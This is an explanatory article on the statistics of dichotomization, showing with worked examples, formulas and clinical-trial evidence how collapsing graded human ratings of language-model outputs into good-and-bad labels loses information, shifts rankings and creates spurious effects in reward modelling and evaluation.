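# What is lost when graded human judgments of model outputs are collapsed into good and bad labels

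## What does it mean to turn graded judgments into good and bad labels?

A graded human judgment is a rating on an ordered scale with more than two levels, given to one model output or to the difference between two. For example, a rater might give an answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, or mark the second of two answers as slightly better. Developers train and evaluate language models on such judgments, and they often first reduce the grades to two labels, such as good and bad, chosen and rejected, or trait present and trait absent. Statisticians use the term dichotomization for replacing a graded or continuous variable with two categories. They have objected to the practice since at least the 1980s because it discards information and can produce false findings.

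### Ratings and comparisons

A rating applies to a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from human judgments, gives a typical scale: 5 for excellent, 4 for good, 3 for okay, 2 for poor and 1 for very poor. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) reports that five points is the most common scale length in research on text generation.

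In a comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and reports which is better and by how much, a margin called the preference strength. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked raters for a score from −3 to +3, where −3 means the first response is much better, −2 better and −1 slightly better, and the positive scores mean the same for the second response. The scale has no zero, so a rater cannot declare a tie, though zeros can appear when the team averages several raters' scores and rounds the result. Other scales put a tie in the middle.

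Subtracting one rating from another turns the two into a comparison. If a rater gives two answers a 5 and a 3, the difference is 2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. The original ratings can't be recovered from the difference, because a 5 and a 3 differ by 2, and so do a 3 and a 1.

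### Five ways to collapse the grades

Suppose raters grade 100 answers from one model. Five answers get a 1, ten get a 2, twenty get a 3, thirty-five get a 4 and thirty get a 5.

The most direct way to collapse these grades is to choose a cutoff, a point on the scale that separates good from bad. Calling 4 and 5 "good" gives 65 good answers and 35 bad ones. A 3 now gets the same label as a 1, and a 4 the same label as a 5, while a 3 and a 4 get opposite labels even though they are adjacent on the scale. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, objected that cutoffs in medical data make patients just either side of them seem very different when they are very similar. In the example, 3,675 pairs of answers have different grades, and 1,400 of those pairs end up with matching labels.

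The choice of cutoff also sets the headline figure. Counting a 3 as good raises the share of good answers to 85 percent, and counting only a 5 lowers it to 30. Very different models can share a figure, too. One with 65 fives and 35 ones scores 65 percent, and so does one with 65 fours and 35 threes, though the first fails badly a third of the time. (Their average grades, 3.60 and 3.65, barely differ either, so averaging is no cure for this particular problem.)

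The usual way to convert graded comparisons is to keep the sign and drop the number, so a −3 and a −1 both become "first response chosen, second rejected." Early work on training from human feedback used an eight-point comparison scale but, as Lambert notes, still reduced the answers to a binary signal for the reward model. Builders of some datasets also turn ratings into binary labels. They pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one, so a 5 against a 4 is recorded the same way as a 5 against a 1.

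Ties have no sign, so teams tend to remove them. Wang and colleagues include ties, scored 0, in their released data but leave them out of reward-model training. Teams can also drop middle grades. In the example, removing the twenty 3s leaves 80 answers, 65 of them good, which raises the share of good answers from 65 to 81 percent although no answer has changed. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that discarding ties loses samples, while merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information. They report that Meta's Llama 3 team incurred both losses by merging the top two of four preference strengths and discarding the others.

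A more drastic version compares only the extreme groups. In the example, that means comparing the five 1s with the thirty 5s and leaving out the other 65 answers. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of AI-generated music, did this with computed measurements rather than human ratings. It took its low group from pieces at or below the 20th percentile of average pitch and its high group from pieces at or above the 80th, with 1,280 samples in each. Leaving out the middle gives a sharp contrast but no evidence about whether the middle behaves like a halfway point.

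Finally, several raters may judge the same item, and a majority vote then reduces their judgments to one label. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote give the same label. The vote can also contradict the average grade. If two raters find the second response slightly better (+1 each) and a third finds the first much better (−3), the second response wins, although the average favors the first. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice. In more than 30 percent of the examples they studied, raters picked opposite winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Reward models trained on the majority labels favored one answer in these contested pairs about as decisively as in pairs where raters agreed. Training on every rater's label did not fix this, so majority voting is not the only cause.

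Teams often stack these steps, voting first, then dropping the ties, then keeping only the sign.

### The score behind the grades

Statisticians usually model grades by assuming a latent score, an unobserved continuous quality that the rater sorts into grades. If the score is drawn as a line from the worst possible answer to the best, four cutoffs divide it into five segments, one for each grade. Every answer sits somewhere on the line, but the rater reports only which segment it falls in. In general, K cutoffs divide the line into K + 1 grades (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019).

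The marks are invisible, but the share of answers in each grade reveals where they lie once one assumes a shape for the latent scores. Bürkner and Vuorre work an example in the forward direction. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two neighboring cutoffs lie at −1 and +1, then the grade between them has probability 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Running the same calculation backward on the 100 answers gives this:

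| Grade | Answers | Segment of the latent score | Label if 4 and 5 are "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | below −1.64 | bad |
| 2 | 10 | −1.64 to −1.04 | bad |
| 3 | 20 | −1.04 to −0.39 | bad |
| 4 | 35 | −0.39 to 0.52 | good |
| 5 | 30 | above 0.52 | good |

Turning the grades into good and bad labels removes three of the four cutoffs and keeps the one at −0.39. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. With two levels, a model of ordered grades reduces to ordinary binary classification with a single cutoff. The same picture applies to comparisons between two answers if the line represents the difference between their scores. The cutoffs then lie on both sides of a middle segment for ties.

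The segments in the table differ in width. Grade 4 covers 0.91 units of the latent score and grade 2 only 0.61. Grades like these are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but, unlike degrees of temperature, are not guaranteed to be equally spaced. Averaging the grades, which gives 3.75 in the example, counts the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though raters may not see the steps as equal. Bürkner and Vuorre suggest that "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" may be much closer in a respondent's mind than "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree."

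Researchers have long disagreed about how much harm the equal-interval assumption does. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) showed that it can lead researchers to detect effects that do not exist and to miss ones that do. Defenders of averaging reply that the common statistical tests still work well when the spacing is unequal. A team that distrusts equal spacing can use ordinal regression, which predicts grades from a latent score and estimates the cutoffs from the data, without assuming anything about the distances between grades. Using two labels would also avoid the question of spacing, but ordinal regression keeps all five grades.

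### What the labels train

Nobody can pay a person to grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies for what the designer wants. The usual version is a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, and it learns from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer is preferred equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Write d for that reward difference, the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. Then:

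Probability that a rater prefers A = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Loss for one pair = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. A reward difference of 1 in favor of the chosen answer gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. If the model scores the rejected answer higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, cautions against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device. The formula also doesn't include preference strength.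 At the same reward difference, pairs that raters marked "slightly better" and "much better" contribute the same loss.

Developers also use labels to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a language model's activations to raise or lower some attribute of its output, such as politeness, without retraining it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The common method, one of several described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), needs two groups of examples, one with the attribute and one without. The developer records the activations for both groups at a chosen layer, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. During generation, the activations h become h + βv, where v is the steering vector and β sets the strength (*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, 2026).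 Developers can use grades to decide which examples belong in each group. In *Persona Matters* (2026), the researchers prompted a model to show a trait or its opposite and kept a response only if an AI judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait, and at least 50 for coherence. A response that scored 51 for the trait therefore counts as much in the average as one that scored 98.

### Why teams collapse the grades anyway

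The habit of reducing ranked pairs to a chosen and a rejected answer, rather than training on the gap between them, comes partly from the loss function. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) attributes it to the wish for data that is easy to optimize on. The Bradley-Terry loss accepts any such pair from any source. Keeping the preference strength requires assigning a number to "slightly better", and Afsharrad and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to choose it. A strong preference could count twice as much as a weak one in training, or three times as much.

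Two labels also make results easy to report, as in "65 percent of the answers were good." Altman and Royston accept that doctors find it helpful to call a patient hypertensive or not, and that grouping can make a table easier to read, but they object to carrying the grouping into the analysis, where it is unnecessary. A two-way split can also reflect something real. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate AI answers to clinical questions, a single incorrect sentence made the whole passage count as incorrect, which is a sensible rule if a patient might act on that sentence.

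A thumbs-up button takes a user one click, and Howcroft and Rieser accept that it is reasonable to start with yes-or-no questions because they are easy and cheap. But they warn that if the differences between systems turn out to be too small for such a coarse scale, the team has paid for data it cannot use. When raters give only a yes or no, later analysis cannot recover the grades, because the raters applied the cutoff before answering.

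The most serious argument for merging grades is that fine distinctions may be mostly noise. *CQA-Eval* merged "agree" with "partially agree," and "disagree" with "partially disagree," because the partial grades added variability and nothing of value. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, human annotators and AI judges checked reports against a list of criteria. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could award partial credit and between 0.72 and 0.76 with only pass and fail. *ResearchRubrics* concluded that partial credit added ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But much of the improvement could come simply from having fewer ways to disagree, because if all grades were equally common, a judge guessing at random would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two.

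## How much information does a cutoff throw away?

Splitting a continuous scale at the middle loses about as much information as discarding a third of the cases. Separating only the top or bottom tenth loses about as much as discarding two-thirds of them. Human grades are already coarser than a continuous scale, so splitting them usually loses less information. In the example of 100 graded answers, a team that counts 4s and 5s as good needs roughly 35 percent more answers to match the precision of the five grades.

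### Splitting a continuous score

Suppose a team wants to know whether an automatic quality measure Y tracks X, the latent score behind human judgments. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. The team replaces X with a label that equals 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it. Let p be the share of answers above the cutoff and h the height of the normal curve at the cutoff.

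The correlation between the label and Y then follows in three steps. The covariance of the label with X is h, because the integral of x times the normal density, from the cutoff upward, equals the density at the cutoff. Y rises by r on average for each unit of X, so the covariance of the label with Y is r × h. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which are 1 for Y and √(p(1 − p)) for the label, gives:

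Correlation after the split = r × h / √(p(1 − p))

At the median, h is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the correlation shrinks to 0.80 of its original size. Squaring this multiplier gives the relative efficiency, the fraction of the sample that would give the same precision with the full scores, because the number of cases needed to detect a small correlation grows with 1/r². The last column below applies this to a true correlation of 0.30, if the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it (80 percent statistical power) in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

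| Split | Correlation multiplied by | Relative efficiency | Cases needed if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 135 |
| 65/35 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 143 |
| 80/20 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 176 |
| 90/10 | 0.585 | 0.34 | 253 |

In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated these losses for psychologists. He found that a median split raises the required sample from 84 to 133, which matches the table to within the error of the approximations. (His abstract gives the efficiency at the median as .647, a misprint for the .637, or 2/π, in the body of the paper.) He also warned against cutting at one standard deviation from the mean, which researchers often do to isolate "clear-cut" cases. That cutoff is equivalent to discarding 55 percent of the sample.

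MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) derived the same formula differently in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* and applied it to a smaller study. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.40, a median split reduces power from 0.84 to 0.63. The full scores would give the same power with 32 cases, so the split has the same effect on power as discarding 36 percent of the sample. Altman and Royston cite these two papers for their own rule of thumb that a median split is like discarding a third of the data.

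The effect of a cutoff in a single sample can differ from the average effect. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.40 and got a sample correlation of 0.30 (p = .03). After a median split, it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = .15). They also simulated 10,000 samples for each of several conditions. With a true correlation of 0.30, the split *raised* the sample correlation in 24 percent of samples of 50 cases and about 4 percent of samples of 300. So if a team tries both graded and binary labels and finds a stronger correlation with the binary ones, that is weak evidence that the binary labels are better, especially if the sample is small.

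The loss grows if the team splits Y as well, for example by comparing a human's good-or-bad label with an automatic judge's pass or fail. MacCallum and colleagues showed that two median splits reduce a correlation of r to 2 × arcsin(r)/π, whereas Cohen had assumed that the second split multiplies the correlation by 0.80 again. The difference is negligible for weak correlations (0.40 falls to 0.26 under the correct formula and to 0.25 under Cohen's) but matters for strong ones. Evans (2024), in *Dichotomisation (1)*, simulated 5,000 pairs of values with a correlation of 0.844, which fell to 0.634 after two median splits. The arcsine formula gives 0.64 and Cohen's shortcut gives 0.54.

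Cohen argued that a split adds error by treating unequal cases as equal, and leaves the existing measurement error in place. He was replying to the claim that fine distinctions are mostly noise. Noise in the scores already lowers the correlation, and the split multiplies what remains by the same 0.80.

### Splitting grades that are already coarse

Nobody observes the latent score, so a team that keeps its grades has already lost something. The fair comparison is between two labels and five grades, and the formula for it comes from clinical trials. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, a paper on software for planning trials, restate a result that the statistician John Whitehead published in 1993. For two groups of equal size, the total sample needed is:

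n = 12 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (d² × (1 − Σp³))

Here z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen significance level and power, and (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85 for the usual 5 percent and 80 percent. The effect, d, is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and Σp³ is the sum of the cubed shares of the grades, averaged over the two groups. This sum is the chance that three answers picked at random all have the same grade, so it measures how common ties are in the data.

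The formula assumes proportional odds, meaning that the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every cutoff. If 65 percent of one model's answers get a 4 or 5 and 30 percent get a 5, then at an odds ratio of 1.5 a better model would get 74 percent and 39 percent. The formula is also an approximation for small effects, but a good one. For a planned influenza trial with six outcome grades and an odds ratio of 1.77, it gives 320 patients, while White and colleagues' more exact method gives 322. With a very large effect, an odds ratio of 5, the formula's sample size gave 88.4 percent power in simulation instead of the intended 90.

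With five equally common grades, 1 − Σp³ is 0.96. With two equally common labels it is 0.75, so a two-level scale needs 28 percent more data. But a cutoff can't divide five equally common grades in half. The best available split is 60/40, which requires 33 percent more data than the five grades.

Take the shares in the running example (5, 10, 20, 35 and 30 percent, from grade 1 to grade 5) as the averages for two models whose answers differ by an odds ratio of 1.5. The formula then gives:

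| Grades kept | 1 − Σp³ | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.921 | 620 |
| Three: 1 to 3 merged, 4, 5 | 0.887 | 650 |
| Two: "good" means 4 or 5 | 0.683 | 840 |
| Two: "good" means 5 | 0.630 | 910 |
| Two: "good" means 3 or more | 0.383 | 1,500 |
| Two: "good" means 2 or more | 0.143 | 4,020 |

The usual cutoff, between 3 and 4, requires 35 percent more answers than keeping all five grades. Moving the cutoff to between 2 and 3 raises the number needed from 840 to 1,500, because 85 percent of the answers then have the same label. Merging the three lowest grades while keeping 4 and 5 separate requires only about 4 percent more answers than using all five, so a team that finds five grades impractical could use three and lose very little information. This agrees with Altman and Royston, who say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

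Splitting a common grade in two helps much more than splitting a rare one. White and colleagues start with a trial that needs 216 patients and has a binary outcome, which they expect to be bad for 40 percent of the control group. Separating out a very bad outcome that affects 1 percent of controls leaves the required number at 216, while dividing the 60 percent with good outcomes into two equal grades reduces it to 154. But they warn that a minor new distinction can outweigh the differences that matter most. A treatment that shortens hospital stays without preventing deaths could then look like one that prevents deaths. Similarly, a model that only improves answers that were already good could look like one that makes fewer serious mistakes.

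Four grades lose more information when they are used unevenly. UVA Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through Whitehead's example, in which doctors rate patients as very good, good, moderate or poor, and half the control group is "good". The trial needs 187 patients and is about 86 percent as efficient as one with a continuous outcome. If the doctors recorded only whether a patient was at least "good", the trial would need about 306 patients by the same formula.

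A median split keeps 64 percent of the information in the first set of calculations and 75 percent in the second. The second figure is higher because proportional odds corresponds to a latent score with a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The exact position of an extreme answer is then less informative about the average, so a label that hides it loses less. With a normal latent score, the cutoff between 3 and 4 in the running example would require 46 percent more answers instead of 35 percent. Real grades won't follow either distribution exactly, so "a third to a half more" is about as precise as the estimate can be.

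### Keeping only the extremes

Dropping the middle wastes less information than splitting at the median when estimating a straight-line relationship, even though it discards cases outright. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace the practice to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Later statisticians found that comparing the top and bottom 27 percent is the best choice when the relationship is weak and the scores are normally distributed.

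Let each group contain a share p of the N cases, and let h again be the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. The average X is h/p in the top group and −h/p in the bottom one. The slope estimate is the difference between the groups' average Y divided by 2h/p, and its variance is p/(2h²) times the variance of the estimate from all N cases. The efficiency relative to using all N cases is therefore 2h²/p. For p = 0.27, h is 0.331 and the efficiency is 81 percent, even though 46 percent of the cases are discarded. For p = 0.50, the formula gives the 64 percent efficiency of a median split. A median split does worse because it gives the many cases near the middle, which provide little information about the slope, as much weight as the extreme ones.

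Using the actual scores within the two extreme groups, instead of the labels "high" and "low", raises the figure from 81 to 95 percent. Preacher and colleagues therefore advise against dichotomizing even after the middle scores have been removed.

The design makes most sense when X is cheap to measure and Y is expensive. A team could score 1,000 answers automatically and pay people to grade only the top 270 and bottom 270. For estimating the slope, each of those human grades would be worth 1.75 grades of randomly chosen answers. Preacher and colleagues stress that the gain exists only when the two designs use the same number of measurements. A team that has already graded all 1,000 answers gains nothing by discarding the middle 460.

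Keeping only the highest and lowest scores distorts the apparent strength of a relationship. If the true correlation is 0.30, the correlation within the top and bottom 27 percent is about 0.38, or 0.36 if the scores are replaced with high and low labels. A median split instead lowers it to 0.24. Selecting the extremes leaves the raw slope correct, so Preacher and colleagues recommend reporting the slope or correcting the correlation for the selection. They had not seen any recent study make that correction.

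They also reject the popular argument that middling scores should be dropped because they are less reliable. In their worked example, a 15-item questionnaire, reliability is 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the outer quarters raises it to 0.88, but only because the combined group is so spread out. Single ratings differ from questionnaires, and a rater may well use 3 out of 5 to mean "not sure". The example shows only that higher reliability after dropping the middle is not evidence that the middle was noisy.

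In a letter that Gelman published as *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, McClelland, a critic of all such groupings, points out that extreme groups lose efficiency as the relationship gets stronger. Selecting extreme cases increases the spread of Y, which the usual calculation ignores. He considers the difference trivial for correlations below 0.5 and agrees that extreme groups are better than a median split, but he would advise strongly against them for an industrial process with very high correlations.

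### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have tested these predictions on real outcomes, because doctors routinely grade recovery on short ordered scales and then report it as favorable or unfavorable. The CRASH trial randomly assigned patients with head injuries to corticosteroids or a placebo, and the steroids increased deaths. Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011), in *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, reanalyzed the six-month outcomes of 9,554 of these patients. They compared the conventional two-way split with an ordinal regression on four grades, from death to good recovery, and adjusted both analyses for the patients' condition at the start.

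Ordinal regression showed a statistically significant harm from steroids, but the two-way split did not. The odds ratio for a worse outcome with steroids was 1.15 under ordinal regression (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.25, P = .0007) and 1.09 under the two-way split (0.98 to 1.21, P = .096).

Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the ordinal analysis as doubling the information because the test statistic rose from 1.66 to 3.41, but part of that rise came from a larger estimated effect. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the ordinal analysis was about as precise as the binary analysis would have been with 60 percent more patients. Steroids mainly affected whether patients died, so the conventional cutoff, between severe and moderate disability, was poorly placed to detect their effect. Splitting outcomes into death and survival gave an odds ratio of 1.27 and a test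 statistic of 4.16, higher than that of the ordinal analysis.

A cutoff can outperform the full scale when an effect is concentrated at that point, which also violates the proportional-odds assumption. But researchers need to know where to put the cutoff beforehand, because choosing the best-looking one afterward makes false positives more likely. Ordinal regression did nearly as well without requiring a cutoff.

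Simulations give a cleaner estimate of the information lost because the true differences are known. In *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome*, Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) assigned patients from a head-injury database and a stroke trial to 250 imaginary hospitals, some better than others. They counted how many of the differing hospitals each analysis detected. Ordinal analysis needed up to 13 percent fewer patients than the favorable-or-unfavorable split in one dataset and up to 32 percent fewer in the other. This means the split needed up to 15 and 47 percent more patients than ordinal analysis, a range that includes the 35 percent in the running example. Ordinal analysis needed up to 37 and 63 percent fewer patients than a split near the bottom of the scale, which separated death and the worst disability from everything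 else.

Other trials have acted on such findings. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* (Murray, Sandset and colleagues, 2011) reports that SCAST, a trial of lowering blood pressure after stroke, made ordinal regression its main analysis, which was equivalent to more than doubling the sample. *Update on the Preventive Antibiotics in Stroke Study (PASS)* reports that the trial switched to an ordinal analysis midway because, at 15 new patients a week, it would have taken unrealistically long to finish.

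Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarizes a study he wrote with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized trials, 66 percent of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had larger samples on average than those with numerical outcomes, but they also had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The researchers conclude that trial designers recruit more patients to make up for uninformative outcomes, but not enough. Some of that loss is unavoidable because outcomes such as death have only two values.

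### When a split costs little

Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, considers dichotomizing a variable justified only when it is highly skewed or has a nonlinear relation to another variable.

Skew is a weak reason to split a continuous variable. Cohen accepted that a split can raise the correlation in extremely skewed data, but he thought such data were uncommon and saw better ways to handle them. Taking logarithms often removes the skew. Another option is the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, so a few huge values can't dominate the result. Even when the data are normal, it is about 95 percent as efficient as the t-test. A contributor to *Dichot Not*, a collection of comments on the practice, cites Irwin and McClelland (2003) as showing that median splits remain a bad idea for very skewed predictors. The hardest case is a variable with many zeros, such as the number of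 seizures in a month. For that case, Erik suggests analyzing separately how many patients have any seizures and how many seizures those patients have.

Streiner's first exception holds better for grades. Suppose 90 percent of answers get a 5, and grades 4 down to 1 get 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent. Whitehead's formula gives 0.271 for all five grades and 0.270 for a split between 5 and everything else. Under proportional odds, the split therefore loses almost no information, because the full scale adds little beyond separating 5s from the rest. Both the full grades and the split need about three and a half times as much data as five evenly used grades, and the better remedy is a scale that distinguishes among the answers now getting a 5. The exception covers only that cutoff. A split between 3 and 4 would need about 60 percent more answers than the full grades.

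The second exception is sound when the relationship is a step. Evans gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. Splitting room temperatures at the set temperature loses no information about whether the heating is on, but splitting them anywhere else badly understates the relationship. A rule that one false sentence makes a medical answer unacceptable creates the same kind of step, at a point known in advance.

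Most nonlinear relationships are curves, though, and a split makes those harder to detect. If raters like medium-length answers and dislike both very short and very long ones, a median split on length could show no difference. The split leaves only two averages to compare, which is too few to show a curve. MacCallum and colleagues recommend plotting the original values and fitting a curve, which can reveal such a pattern.

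## How can a cutoff create effects that are not there?

A cutoff can create false effects as well as hide real ones. It can reverse the ranking of two models, make one attribute's effect look like another's, and make the same improvement look larger on some prompts than on others. Most of these errors are biases, so collecting more data does not remove them and makes a false result more likely to reach statistical significance.

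### The winner can depend on the cutoff

Suppose raters grade the answers of two models from 1 to 5. Model A is steady, with 5, 10, 20, 60 and 5 percent of its answers in the five grades. Model B is erratic, with 20, 15, 10, 15 and 40 percent. Their shares of good answers are:

| Grades counted as good | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 95% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 85% | 65% |
| 4 or 5 | 65% | 55% |
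| 5 only | 5% | 40% |

Model A wins by 10 percentage points if a 4 counts as good, and model B wins by 35 if only a 5 does. With 200 answers from each model, both differences are statistically significant, but the difference between the average grades, 3.5 for A and 3.4 for B, is not. All the percentages are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from one cutoff alone that either model is simply better.

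Even when one model is better at every cutoff, the size of its advantage depends on the cutoff. Ragland (1992), in *Dichotomizing continuous outcome variables*, illustrated this with two groups and a normally distributed outcome. The ratio between the groups' rates of exceeding the cutoff rises as the cutoff moves up. If one model's latent scores are half a standard deviation above another's, it passes 1.05 times as often at a cutoff that 93 percent of the weaker model's answers pass, and 2.4 times as often at one that only 7 percent pass. Two teams using different cutoffs could therefore report very different advantages for the same pair of models.

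Trying several cutoffs and reporting the most convincing one can produce an effect that isn't there. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) criticized cancer researchers for doing this with tumor markers. They tried each observed value of the marker as a cutoff, tested the difference in survival between the two groups, and kept the cutoff with the lowest P value. Altman and three colleagues had shown in 1994 that this search raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to around 40 percent, and that a P value of 0.002 found this way is only as strong as 0.05 would be without the search. When Altman corrected one breast cancer study's results for the search, its P values rose from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06. According to a statistics guide from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the true error rate behind a P value of 0.05 found this way can exceed 53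 percent.

A result found this way may even reverse in another group. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* examined whether a gene's activity predicts survival with brain cancer. In one group of patients, the best-looking cutoff gave a P value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. High activity was associated with shorter survival in that group but longer survival in another.

Five human grades allow only four cutoffs. With the shares in the running example (5, 10, 20, 35 and 30 percent), trying all four raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 16 percent. An automatic judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 allows many more cutoffs, so a team that tunes its pass mark on the results it wants to report has a false-positive rate closer to Altman's 40 percent. Altman and Royston add that the search exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes its confidence interval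 too narrow. They prefer taking the cutoff from earlier studies or using the median, although the median differs from sample to sample, so a score above the median in one study may be below it in the next.

### A split leaves confounding behind

Researchers often want to know whether raters reward an attribute for its own sake. Longer answers may win more often because raters like length, or because longer answers tend to be better. In the second case, quality is a confounder, a variable that creates a link between length and preference because it is related to both. Researchers usually adjust for quality and check whether any link remains.

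Suppose that quality has a correlation of 0.50 with how strongly raters prefer an answer and 0.70 with its length, and that length has no effect of its own. Length and preference then have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, all of it due to quality. If the team adjusts for the full quality scores, the link disappears. But suppose it first splits quality at the median into good and bad. The split multiplies both of quality's correlations by 0.80, and the partial correlation, which is what remains between length and preference after the adjustment, is:

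(0.35 − 0.40 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.56²)) = 0.17

This happens because the two labels capture only 64 percent of the variation in quality, and the rest remains within each group. Among the answers labeled good, the best are still longer than the decent ones, and raters still prefer them. Some of the preference that comes from quality therefore looks like an effect of length.

With 400 answers, even a partial correlation as small as 0.17 has a P value below 0.001. A team testing for an effect of length at the 5 percent level would wrongly find one about 38 percent of the time with 100 answers and 92 percent of the time with 400. Austin and Brunner (2004), in *Inflation of the type I error rate when a continuous confounding variable is categorized*, showed this rise in false positives for logistic regression, the standard method for predicting an outcome with two values. Their result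 is relevant to preference data because fitting a Bradley-Terry model to chosen and rejected answers is a form of logistic regression.

Keeping five grades greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With the shares in the running example, the false partial correlation falls from 0.17 to about 0.06, and the false-positive rate with 400 answers falls from 92 percent to about 24 percent. Even exact scores would leave some confounding if raters were inconsistent. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, showed that measurement error alone can inflate the false-positive rate in this way. So a finding that raters favor length "after controlling for quality" deserves some suspicion however the team recorded quality, and much more if the team used only two labels.

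### Splitting two attributes at once

The psychologists Maxwell and Delaney showed in 1993 that splitting two related predictors in the same analysis is likely to create a false effect if one of them has no effect of its own. The false effect comes from bias, not from an unlucky sample. Some researchers defend a split as the cautious choice, arguing that an effect must be strong if it is significant even after they have thrown information away, but that reasoning fails in this case.

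MacCallum and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two predictors, which we can treat as an answer's accuracy and politeness, with user satisfaction as the outcome. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with satisfaction, politeness has a correlation of 0.35 with satisfaction, and the correlation between accuracy and politeness is 0.50. With the full scores, regression gives accuracy a coefficient of 0.70 and politeness a coefficient of zero. After both predictors are split at their medians, politeness has a significant effect (p = .02). A team could take this as a reason to train for politeness, even though politeness has no effect on satisfaction in this example.

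In the letter that Gelman published, McClelland worked out how the mixing happens. When two normally distributed predictors have a correlation of 0.50, splitting each at its median reduces the correlation to 0.33, so the regression adjusts for too little overlap. Each predictor's estimated effect becomes five parts its own effect and one part the other's. A predictor with no effect therefore appears to have a sixth of the other's effect.

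Comparing only extreme cases causes a similar problem in a different way. McClelland divided both predictors into thirds and kept only the four corners, where each predictor is either high or low. This *raised* the correlation between them from 0.50 to 0.70. In a simulation where the first predictor had an effect of 1 and the second had none, an analysis that treated the four corners as a balanced experiment estimated their effects as 0.96 and 0.11. As the previous section explained, extreme groups lose less information than a median split, but that advantage applies to a single predictor.

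### An equal improvement can look unequal

In a statistical interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, for example when a new training method helps more on easy prompts than on hard ones. Cutoffs can easily make interactions appear where there are none.

Suppose the new method raises the latent score of every answer by half a standard deviation. The cutoff for a pass is the same everywhere, but prompts differ in how far the typical answer is from it:

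| Prompts | Passed before | Passed after | Gain in points | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 98% | 4 | 1.05 |
| Medium | 50% | 69% | 19 | 1.4 |
| Hard | 7% | 16% | 9 | 2.4 |

The gain is largest where many answers are just below the cutoff, because a small improvement moves those answers over it. The team would conclude that the method works twice as well on medium prompts as on hard ones if it compared percentage points, but that it works better on hard prompts if it compared ratios. Both conclusions are wrong, since every answer improved by the same amount.

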